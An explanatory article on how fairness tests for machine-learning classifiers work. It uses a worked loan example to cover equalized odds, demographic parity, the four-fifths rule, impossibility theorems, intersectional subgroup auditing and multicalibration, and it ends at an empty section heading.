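# Bias tests and adversarial debiasing in machine learning: what they can and cannot show

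## What a bias test compares

A bias test checks whether a machine-learning model treats groups of people differently in a way that counts as unfair. Such models inform decisions about loans, jobs, welfare and pretrial detention, as Mitchell, Potash and colleagues describe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018). The tester runs the model on records of people whose group and true outcome are known, counts its decisions separately for each group, and compares the counts. The tester must also decide which counts should match, which is harder and can't be settled by counting.

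### How developers train and test a classifier

Most of these models are classifiers. A classifier takes facts about a case, called inputs, and predicts something unknown. For a loan applicant, the inputs might be income, debts and payment history, and the prediction is whether the applicant would repay. The classifier usually computes a score between 0 and 1 first. The lender then picks a threshold, approves every applicant who scores above it and refuses the rest.

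A model learns its scoring rule from past cases with known outcomes, such as ten years of loans with a record of who repaid. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps to bring its guesses closer to the recorded outcomes. A model can do very well on its training cases by memorising their quirks, so developers set part of the data aside before training and test the model on it afterwards. A bias test normally uses the same held-out data, split by group. These data come from the same source as the training data, so a good result is evidence about similar people, but much weaker evidence about applicants in another region or in five years' time.

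### Why deleting the protected attribute does not help

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or age, that should not lead a model to treat people unfairly. Discrimination law lists such attributes for employment, credit and housing. In other areas, which attributes to protect depends on local history and the model's purpose.

One precaution against bias is to leave the attribute out of the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismissed it as ineffective because of "redundant encodings", meaning ways of predicting the attribute from the other inputs.

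A simulation in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) shows how this happens. It assigns each simulated person to one of two groups by coin flip and gives each a hidden quantity (financial health, for example) that averages one unit higher in one group. The model receives the group label and a noisy measurement of the hidden quantity, and predicts an outcome that depends on that quantity. If the developers delete the label, the model still uses the measurement because it helps predict the outcome, and the measurement's average still differs by one unit between the groups. Someone who guessed the group from the measurement alone would be right about 64% of the time.

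That is a weak signal, but real datasets contain many weak signals. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A whole browsing history reveals much more than one such visit. Suppose the average of each input differs between two equally large groups by only a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), and the inputs vary independently. One input then identifies the group correctly 52% of the time, a hundred inputs 69%, and a thousand 94%, so a model with a thousand such inputs hardly needs the group label.

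Proxies are inputs that stand in for a protected attribute. In lending, they include ZIP codes, surnames and occupations, according to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* by Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart. Lenders rarely have an applicant's group on record, so to test for bias they commonly estimate it from surname and address. The estimate is usable only because surname and address carry information about the applicant's group.

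The lender could also delete the proxies, but deleting every one would remove much of what makes the model useful. In Sharma's example, the length of someone's credit history helps to predict repayment and also indicates their age. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Barocas and Selbst, who observed that criteria which are "genuinely relevant" to a decision can also be reliable proxies for group membership.

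Adversarial debiasing, the method that Zhang and colleagues describe, instead changes the training by adding a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output. The first model, the predictor, is trained to do its task well while making the adversary fail.

### One loan model, several verdicts

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict who will repay a loan, and receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A 600 applicants would repay, and in group B 400 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome the model predicts, so the base rates here are 60% and 40%. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of the people who would not.

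| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 540 | 360 |
| Would repay, refused | 60 | 40 |
| Would not repay, approved | 80 | 120 |
| Would not repay, refused | 320 | 480 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 48% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 87% | 75% |

The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the model approves. The false positive rate is the share of non-repayers whom it approves. Precision starts from the approvals: of the people whom the model approves, how many repay? In group A that is 540 out of 620, in group B 360 out of 480. (In models that predict default, developers often count default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the two kinds of error. *Classification* calls this a frequent source of confusion.)

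Hardt and colleagues proposed a criterion called equalized odds, under which every group must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Writing $\hat{Y}=1$ for an approval, $Y$ for the true outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default) and $G$ for the group, the condition is

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

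The loan model meets this criterion exactly. It also meets equal opportunity, a weaker criterion from the same paper that keeps only the $y=1$ half. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The model here fails because it gives positive predictions to 62% of one group and 48% of the other. A fairness gap is the difference between groups on the rate that a chosen criterion requires to be equal, so it means little unless the criterion is named. For this model, the gap is 14 percentage points under demographic parity and zero under equalized odds.

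Regulators have often preferred a ratio to a difference. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, so group B's is 48/62, or 0.77. New York City requires this calculation in audits of automated hiring tools (DCWP, *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144*, 2023). The customary pass mark is four-fifths. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. This is a hiring rule, but Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, report that many efforts to build fair algorithms refer to it as a measure of legal compliance. The loan model would narrowly fail it. A ratio and a difference can lead to different conclusions. Approval rates of 95% and 81% are 14 points apart, the same gap as in the loan model, but their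 ratio of 0.85 would pass.

Calibration by group means that a given risk score corresponds to the same real frequency of the outcome in every group. The example contains decisions rather than scores, but each decision can be treated as a score. The model approves 1,100 people, of whom 900 repay, so a lender might give everyone approved an 82% chance of repaying. That figure is too low for group A, where 87% repay, and too high for group B, where 75% do, so the model also fails this test. The refusals differ too, since about 16% of the people refused in group A would have repaid, compared with about 8% in group B.

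Calibration by group is often the easiest of these properties to get. *Classification* describes a standard model trained, without any fairness measures, to predict income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida. The model's scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. To get this result, a model must be able to infer group membership from its inputs, an ability that developers hope to remove when they delete the protected attribute.

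Two variations on the loan example suggest that no single figure should be trusted to give the right verdict on a model. In the first, a perfect model approves exactly the people who would repay, who make up 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Its impact ratio is 0.67, worse than the original model's. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly because it can rule out a model that makes no mistakes. In the second variation, a lender keeps the original model for group A and fills 620 places in group B by lottery. Demographic parity holds and the impact ratio is 1, but a repayer in group B now has a 62% chance of a loan, against 90% in group A. Only about 248 of the 620 borrowers in group B will repay, and the defaults are then recorded as group B's history.

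Nor could a cleverer model pass everything here, since with unequal base rates and imperfect predictions the main criteria provably conflict.

### From a difference to an unfair difference

People use the word "bias" both for a statistical difference between groups and for an unfair one. The 14-point gap in approvals is a statistical difference, but whether it is unfair depends on things the table doesn't show, such as why the base rates differ and how much a refusal harms the applicant.

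Group B's 40% base rate might be a mistake in the data. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some measures of past repayment cover only loans from formal banks, and that immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so the records may understate how reliably they repay. The 40% might instead be accurate and reflect an unjust history, which Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias. Better records would correct a mismeasured rate, but if the rate is accurate, someone would still have to decide whether the lender should make up for the injustice behind it.

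Equalized odds also doesn't account for how much harm each mistaken refusal does. The model turns away one in ten of the people in each group who would repay. Those rates would still match if the people refused in group A wanted holiday homes and the people refused in group B wanted to pay for college, even though the refusals would do unequal harm.

More data of the same kind cannot settle such questions. Every criterion above is calculated from the eight counts in the table, which record only group, decision and outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious. They proved that two situations can produce identical statistics even when the inputs, the outcome and the protected attribute depend on one another in different ways, so that the situations differ in how fair they seem. Because an oblivious test cannot distinguish them, a judgement has to come from outside the test. This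 is why Mitchell and colleagues write that any definition of fairness "necessarily encodes social goals in mathematical formalism".

US law includes such judgements, and some of them changed in 2026. Disparate impact is the legal term for a disproportionate effect of a neutral-looking rule. A National Consumer Law Center press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), describes disparate-impact liability as a ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and lack a legitimate business justification. By that description, a gap alone was never enough to make a lender liable. On July 21, a rule from the federal consumer finance regulator, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), removed this liability under the main federal credit discrimination statute. The Center represents two organisations that are suing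 to stop the rule. Disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. A ratio of 0.77 can therefore expose a lender to a federal claim over mortgages but not over credit cards.

The four-fifths rule is in doubt too. The Justice Department declared the guidelines that contain it unlawful in an opinion of June 9, 2026, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

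### What a complete test suite would need

A test suite is a fixed set of tests that a model must pass, together with their data, metrics and pass marks. Passing would show that a model treats nobody unfairly only if the suite had an agreed criterion of fairness, a full list of groups, valid measurements, and results that still hold when the model is in use.

Whether the loan model passes depends on the criterion, since it meets equalized odds and equal opportunity but fails the rest. The example has only two groups, while real applicants each have a sex, an ethnicity and an age. A test that finds matching figures for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, can still miss a gap that affects only Black women.

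The table requires knowing who would have repaid, but a lender never finds out what the 900 refused applicants would have done. Mitchell and colleagues call this problem selective labels. The lender can compute precision for each group from its 1,100 loans, but not the true positive rate, which also depends on the 100 refused applicants who would have repaid. So although the model satisfies the demanding criterion of equalized odds, the lender could not confirm this from its own loan records.

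A bias test's results can also change when the applicants change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a local employer closes and group B's base rate falls from 40% to 30%, while the model still approves 90% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers. Its approval rate in group B drops to 41%, its precision there to 66%, and its impact ratio to 0.66.

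## Why one model cannot pass every fairness test

When base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, one model cannot satisfy every criterion of fairness. This follows from simple arithmetic. A test suite therefore cannot require all the criteria at once, and people have to agree on which to use.

### How error rates determine precision

Take a group of loan applicants with base rate $p$, and write TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. Repayers whom the model approves make up a share $\text{TPR} \times p$ of the group, and defaulters whom it approves make up $\text{FPR} \times (1-p)$. Precision is the repayers' share of all approvals, so dividing bad approvals by good ones gives

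$$\frac{\text{FPR} \times (1-p)}{\text{TPR} \times p} = \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

Rearranging this gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain a public dispute about bias:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

In group A of the loan example, the right-hand side is 1.5 × (80/540) × 0.9, or 0.2. In group B it is 0.67 × (120/360) × 0.9, which is also 0.2. The first factor, $p/(1-p)$, is the odds of repayment, and it is 2.25 times as large in group A. If both error rates match, the middle factor, which is the ratio of bad approvals to good ones, must be 2.25 times as large in group B. The lender gets one bad approval for every 6.75 good ones in group A and one for every three in group B.

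The lender could equalize precision instead. It would have to cut group B's false positive rate to about 9% to reach 87% precision in that group while still approving 90% of its repayers. A defaulter in group A would then be more than twice as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in group B.

A model that never approves a defaulter is a small exception, because its precision is 100% in every group even if it misses some repayers. But the groups then differ in the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. If the model approves 90% of repayers in each group and no defaulters, that share is 13% in group A and 6% in group B.

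Chouldechova examined a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score had about equal precision for both groups, meaning that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right. Both claims were accurate, because the groups reoffended at different rates. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision, the ratio of false to true positive rates then has to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, wherever the court sets the cutoff. Chouldechova also calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black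 defendants to the white level, while keeping precision equal, would make the score miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

### The same conflict in risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions:

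- calibration by group;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who truly have the outcome get the same average score in each group;
- balance for the negative class, which is the same condition for people who do not have it.

They assume that the scorer already knows how often people with each combination of inputs have the outcome, and they allow any scoring method, including human judgement. Even under these favourable assumptions, all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

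The loan example shows why. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of repayers, so the average score equals the base rate: 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Let $y$ be the average score of repayers and $x$ the average score of defaulters. The balance conditions make these the same in both groups, so

$$0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4.$$

Adding the equations gives $y + x = 1$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $y - x = 1$. The only solution is $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score would satisfy all three conditions, but it would not help a lender choose borrowers.

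### What demographic parity costs

Calibration also rules out demographic parity in the scores, since the groups' average scores must differ by as much as their base rates do. Equalized odds conflicts with demographic parity too. When error rates match across groups, the gap in approval rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For the loan model, that is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points, which is the gap it has. The lender could close this gap and keep equalized odds only with a model that approves defaulters as often as repayers.

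*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this to models that only partly satisfy the criteria. For any yes-or-no model, the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) is at least the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR) in either group. A lender can trade one gap for the other, but can bring the total below that limit only by making the model less informative.

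Demographic parity also limits accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in base rates, which is 0.2 here. The reason is that only mistakes can make the number of approvals in a group differ from its number of repayers. If 600 people would repay and the lender approves 500, it must have refused at least 100 repayers. With the same approval rate $r$ in both groups,

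$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B \ge |0.6 - r| + |r - 0.4| \ge 0.2.$$

Even a lender with perfect foresight faces this limit. If it approves 500 people in each group, it refuses 100 repayers in group A and lends to 100 defaulters in group B. If it approves 600 in each, it makes no mistakes in group A and 200 in group B. As long as it approves the same number in each group, at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more, and all the errors can fall on one group. Overall accuracy may hide a high error rate in a small group. If group B made up 5% of applicants, a 20% error rate there would add only one percentage point to the lender's overall error rate.

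The bound matters most for accurate models. The original loan model's error rates are 14% and 16%, which sum to 30%, so the bound alone doesn't show that demographic parity would make this lender's model less accurate. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, found the same conflicts in models trained to hide group membership.

### How much room approximate tests leave

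Few testers require exact equality, and the tests conflict less when small differences are allowed. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that stay within a given tolerance across two groups. They found many such combinations when the tolerance was five percentage points and the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

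A model can also pass all three tests within a tolerance in the loan example, despite the 20-point difference in repayment rates. Suppose a more accurate model still approves 90% of repayers in both groups, but only 12% of defaulters in group A and 7% in group B. Its precision is 92% in group A and 90% in group B, so it passes all three tests at a five-point tolerance. Small adjustments to the original model can't achieve this, because its false positive rate is too high. The five-point tolerance still allows a large relative difference, since a defaulter in group A is 1.7 times as likely to get a loan as one in group B. The approval rates are also further apart than before, at 59% and 40%, so improving on three criteria has worsened a fourth, equal approval rates.

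Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that would satisfy the three tests without reducing precision, and often found them. In census data on travel times, where base rates across racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%, selections of 5% to 55% of people worked. No selection worked for one result on a Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 11% for boys and 4% for girls. The identity helps to explain this difference because it depends on odds rather than percentage points, and a small percentage-point gap between rare outcomes can be a large gap in odds. The search used people's true outcomes, so it shows that such selections exist, but a developer who has only the inputs may not be able to find a model that makes them.

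Another way to avoid the conflict is to require calibration of the scores and equal error rates only of the decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied when both can hold. For example, the original loan model could give the people it approves a score of 0.87 in group A and 0.75 in group B, and the people it refuses 0.16 and 0.08. Each score then matches the real repayment rate of the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated within each group, and a cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the old decisions with their equal error rates.

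This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, whose balance conditions cover the whole range of scores. Repayers' scores average 0.80 in group A and 0.68 in group B, so balance fails. A lender that uses one cutoff may not care about this difference, but its decisions would still have unequal precision across the two groups, and it had to use group membership to set the scores.

The theorems also treat base rates as fixed, but a lending rule can change how people behave. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes rules under which equal error rates and equal precision both hold once people respond to them. By the identity, a rule that makes some false positives can achieve this only if people's responses make the base rates equal. That may be a good reason to choose a particular lending policy, but it doesn't help a model pass a test on existing records.

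### Whether fairness requires these criteria

A fair model may not need to meet all the criteria. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) considered eleven statistical criteria from the literature and argued that only calibration by group might be necessary for fairness.

In Hedden's thought experiment, each person receives a coin at random and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads whenever it is above 0.5. Hedden supposes that the coins then land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

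| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm's scores are calibrated in both rooms, but it violates the other ten criteria, even though the base rates are equal. The gaps appear because room A's coins are easier to predict. The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant information, and predicts as well as anyone could. If this algorithm is fair, Hedden argues, none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

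Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that each coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a borrower's risk score is based on how similar borrowers behaved. A lender can't observe the same applicant taking out the same loan repeatedly. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging people by other people's records conflicts with a right to individual treatment, so fairness may require extra conditions on how errors are distributed, such as equalized odds. Hedden's coin example can't rule this out, because no one's label in it depends on other people.

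Hedden partly anticipated this reply. He replaced the coins with any calibrated prediction about people, such as loan default, and again assigned people to rooms at random. The same gaps can appear, and it still seems wrong to call the algorithm unfair to anyone because of their room. But he concedes that rooms are unlike race or gender, which affect people's circumstances and have been grounds for oppression. Random assignment can also easily produce large gaps between rooms of twenty people, but rooms of twenty thousand would hold nearly the same mix of people. So a large gap between large real groups usually has a cause worth looking for. Hedden accepts that such a gap can be evidence of unfairness, and his argument is most persuasive as a warning against treating it as proof.

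Calibration alone would be a very weak test of fairness. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan. A lender could give everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B a score of 0.4, then approve scores above 0.5. The scores would be calibrated, but the lender would approve all of group A and nobody in group B. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and suggests that fairness may also restrict which inputs a model uses.

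Adding more criteria doesn't make a set of tests complete either. Smola and Smola proved that whenever two groups' inputs have different distributions, a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still violate another one, even if base rates are equal. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, and if the distributions differ, there is always another quantity whose average differs. In their theorem, however, any such difference counts as unfairness, so Hedden's rooms would be unfair because they hold different coins. A finite list cannot rule out every difference between groups, but someone still has to judge which differences matter.

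### Choosing a criterion

One way to choose a fairness test is to ask which mistake does the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three examples. For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. In a court's detention decision, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. For a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold, calibration matters most, because otherwise the same score would mean different risks for different patients.

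Choosing a fairness test is easier when one kind of mistake is clearly worse. In lending, both kinds do harm. Wrongly refusing a loan denies the applicant an opportunity, which is a reason to use equal opportunity as the test. But a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too, which is a reason to compare false positive rates or precision. The harm also depends on what an organisation does with a prediction. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Convenience can also influence the choice, because demographic parity needs no record of true outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) presents this as a practical advantage.

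A suite can still measure every criterion, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) recommends reporting several metrics because a single one can obscure the trade-off. But the theorems limit which pass marks a model can meet at the same time. Whoever writes the suite has to leave out some criteria or set tolerances loose enough for an imperfect model to meet, and whether a model passes depends on that choice. For example, the more accurate loan model, with false positive rates of 12% and 7%, passes a suite that requires error rates and precision to be within five points between groups, but it fails the four-fifths rule with an impact ratio of 0.68.

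## Why the list of groups to test cannot be completed

Suppose the people who write a test suite agree on equal opportunity as their criterion, which requires the model to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in every group. They still have to list the groups. No list can include every group that might matter, because the number of possible groups grows much faster than the data. If a list did include them all, every model that makes mistakes would fail the test.

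### How many people the tests need

Intersectional subgroups are groups defined by two or more protected attributes together. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands and disability status give 2 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 120 of them. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 subgroups, even without age, for a European audit with twelve nationalities, nine ethnic backgrounds, three gender categories and three yes-or-no attributes.

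Suppose the model approves 90% of repayers in one subgroup and 85% in another. A tester who checks only a few people from each could easily miss this gap. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of repayers they need in each subgroup is then about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.15}{(0.90 - 0.85)^2} \approx 680.$$

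The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The top of the fraction measures how much the two observed rates vary by chance, and the bottom is the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people.

For 120 subgroups, this comes to about 82,000 repayers. Defaulters don't count towards the total, because the true positive rate covers only repayers. If the outcome were a disease that one person in ten has, the tester would need about 820,000 people. These totals assume that the subgroups are equally large. If one subgroup made up only one in 2,000 repayers, the tester would need records on about 1.4 million repayers to find 680 of its members.

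### False alarms and missed gaps

Suppose the model treats all 120 subgroups equally, and the tester runs one test for each at the 5% level. On average, six tests will still report a gap. More data won't reduce this number, because the significance level sets it. The tester could divide the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. But detecting the same five-point gap then takes about 1,660 repayers per subgroup instead of 680. The method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups.

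Tests can also miss real gaps. With 100 repayers in each subgroup, a single test would detect the gap between approval rates of 90% and 85% only about 19% of the time. The other 81% of the time, the tester would report "no significant difference", even though repayers in one subgroup are one and a half times as likely to be refused. That result means the data are compatible with equal rates, but data from small samples are also compatible with a wide range of gaps.

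To show that two rates are close, a tester has to name the largest acceptable gap and then check that the data rule out anything larger. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, therefore treat flagging the groups a model serves badly and certifying the groups it serves adequately as separate tasks. Himmelreich and colleagues ask whether a model performs well enough for every group, rather than equally well. They distinguish an optimist, who presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, from a pessimist, who presumes that it is unfair until the data show otherwise. If the model approves 17 of the 20 people in a subgroup who would repay a loan, their formula gives a range from 72% to 98%. Because that range includes both 75% and 95%, an optimist could pass the model even if the required rate were 95%, and a pessimist would fail it even if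 the required rate were 75%.

The optimist's rule also gives developers a reason not to collect more data, since a small sample makes the model less likely to fail. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect on benchmark datasets and found that the optimist's score tended to rise as they added data. But they also trained the models on the extra data, which tended to improve the models.

Better statistics can only partly make up for small groups. In its simulations, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) randomly divided 1,000 people into 26 groups, averaging about 38 people each, and tested for groups whose average was more than a quarter of a standard deviation above a reference value. If the data are normally distributed, the true average of a 38-person group must be about 0.65 standard deviations above the reference for even a single uncorrected test to have an 80% chance of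 flagging it.

### Fairness gerrymandering

A tester short of data might check each protected attribute separately. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show how this can miss severe bias. In their example, a population is half men and half women, and half Black and half white, with sex and race independent. The model approves only Black men and white women, so approval rates are equal by sex and by race even though every Black woman and every white man is rejected.

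| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lending model can satisfy demographic parity by sex and by race yet refuse every Black woman and every white man. If repayment is unrelated to sex and race, the model also satisfies equal opportunity for each attribute. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It needn't be deliberate, since they found similar violations in models they trained on real data with standard methods.

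Testing the four combinations would expose this model, but the same problem can occur with three attributes. Suppose three unrelated yes-or-no attributes are each present in half the population, and a model approves everyone who has an odd number of them and rejects everyone else. Every subgroup defined by one or two attributes has a 50% approval rate. Of the eight subgroups defined by all three, four have a rate of 100% and four have a rate of 0%. Passing tests on every pair of attributes therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment of groups defined by three.

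### Searching for unfair groups

Instead of listing subgroups, an auditor can search for them. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to a general problem in machine learning. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants, and the auditor tries to predict its decisions from protected attributes alone. If a subgroup makes up a share $\alpha$ of applicants and its approval rate differs from the overall rate by $\beta$, the auditor can use membership to predict decisions with accuracy

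$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\alpha\beta.$$

In the gerrymandering example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below average. An auditor who predicts refusal for Black women and approval for everyone else is right 75% of the time. An auditor who uses only sex or only race is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Finding an unfair subgroup therefore amounts to finding a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than chance.

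Computer scientists call this task weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means no rule has to fit the data perfectly, and "weak" means the learner only has to do somewhat better than guessing. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the rules are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. A computer can easily check 120 subgroups one by one, but 30 yes-or-no attributes produce about a billion full combinations.

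Ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data despite such worst-case results. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression methods to search for unfair subgroups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained models whose false positive rates were roughly equal across the subgroups they considered. But an unfair subgroup may still exist when such a search finds nothing, because the method isn't guaranteed to find it.

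Their approach also needs less data than the figures above suggest, because it multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so a large gap in a tiny subgroup has little effect on the result. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has practically no protection. If the population is divided into 120 equal subgroups, each makes up 0.83%, so a model could refuse every member of one subgroup, approve everyone else, and still pass the test.

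The weighting can also penalise developers for collecting more data on a small group. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the dataset, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the developers collect more records from that group and raise its share to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14, assuming the accuracies don't change.

However, a test suite has to limit which groups count. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. In the earlier loan example, the 100 refused repayers form a group with a true positive rate of zero. Nobody could have picked out this group before the outcomes were known, so it seems unreasonable to fail the model for it. But whoever sets the limit may leave out a group that matters.

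### What multicalibration covers

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger version of calibration by group called multicalibration. It requires a model's scores to be approximately right within every group in a large collection $\mathcal{C}$, and the groups may overlap. Writing $f(X)$ for the score of a person with inputs $X$, the condition is roughly

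$$\left| P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=v,\ X \in S) - v \right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } S \text{ in } \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } v,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the permitted error.

This rules out some of the abuses that ordinary calibration allows, such as the earlier lender's score of 0.4 for everyone in group B. If the collection includes members of group B with steady jobs, and 70% of them would repay, a score of 0.4 is wrong for them. The algorithm looks for errors like this, corrects the scores, and repeats until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that making a model fair in this sense needn't make it less accurate.

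The guarantee covers only groups that are in the collection and above a minimum size. It assumes the recorded outcomes are correct, so it can't repair biased data. It also doesn't equalise error rates, which can differ between groups even when the scores are calibrated, as in Hedden's coin example.

Multicalibration also requires more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the sample needed for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for calibration without groups. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data rather than 100. The difference arises when the number of groups may grow as the permitted error shrinks. For a fixed list of groups, the rate stays at $1/\varepsilon^2$, though a long list may still require a much larger sample.

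*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method that works at scale, running on hundreds of models at Meta. It reports that engineers often struggle to define the groups they want to protect, and that definitions change with law and policy. The algorithm needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the badly calibrated regions itself. On 11 public datasets, it reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across a very large set of automatically generated groups. The reductions ranged from 3% to 93%, so substantial errors can remain, and someone still has to choose the features.

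Older multicalibration methods did worse in the same comparison. The original algorithm reduced the error by only 1.4% on average, while isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method that ignores groups, reduced it by 9.6%. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, the original algorithm did better, reducing the error by 36% compared with 16% for isotonic regression. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) also cites earlier experiments in which ordinary calibration sometimes did better than setting data aside for a separate multicalibration step.

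### Automated searches for discriminatory inputs

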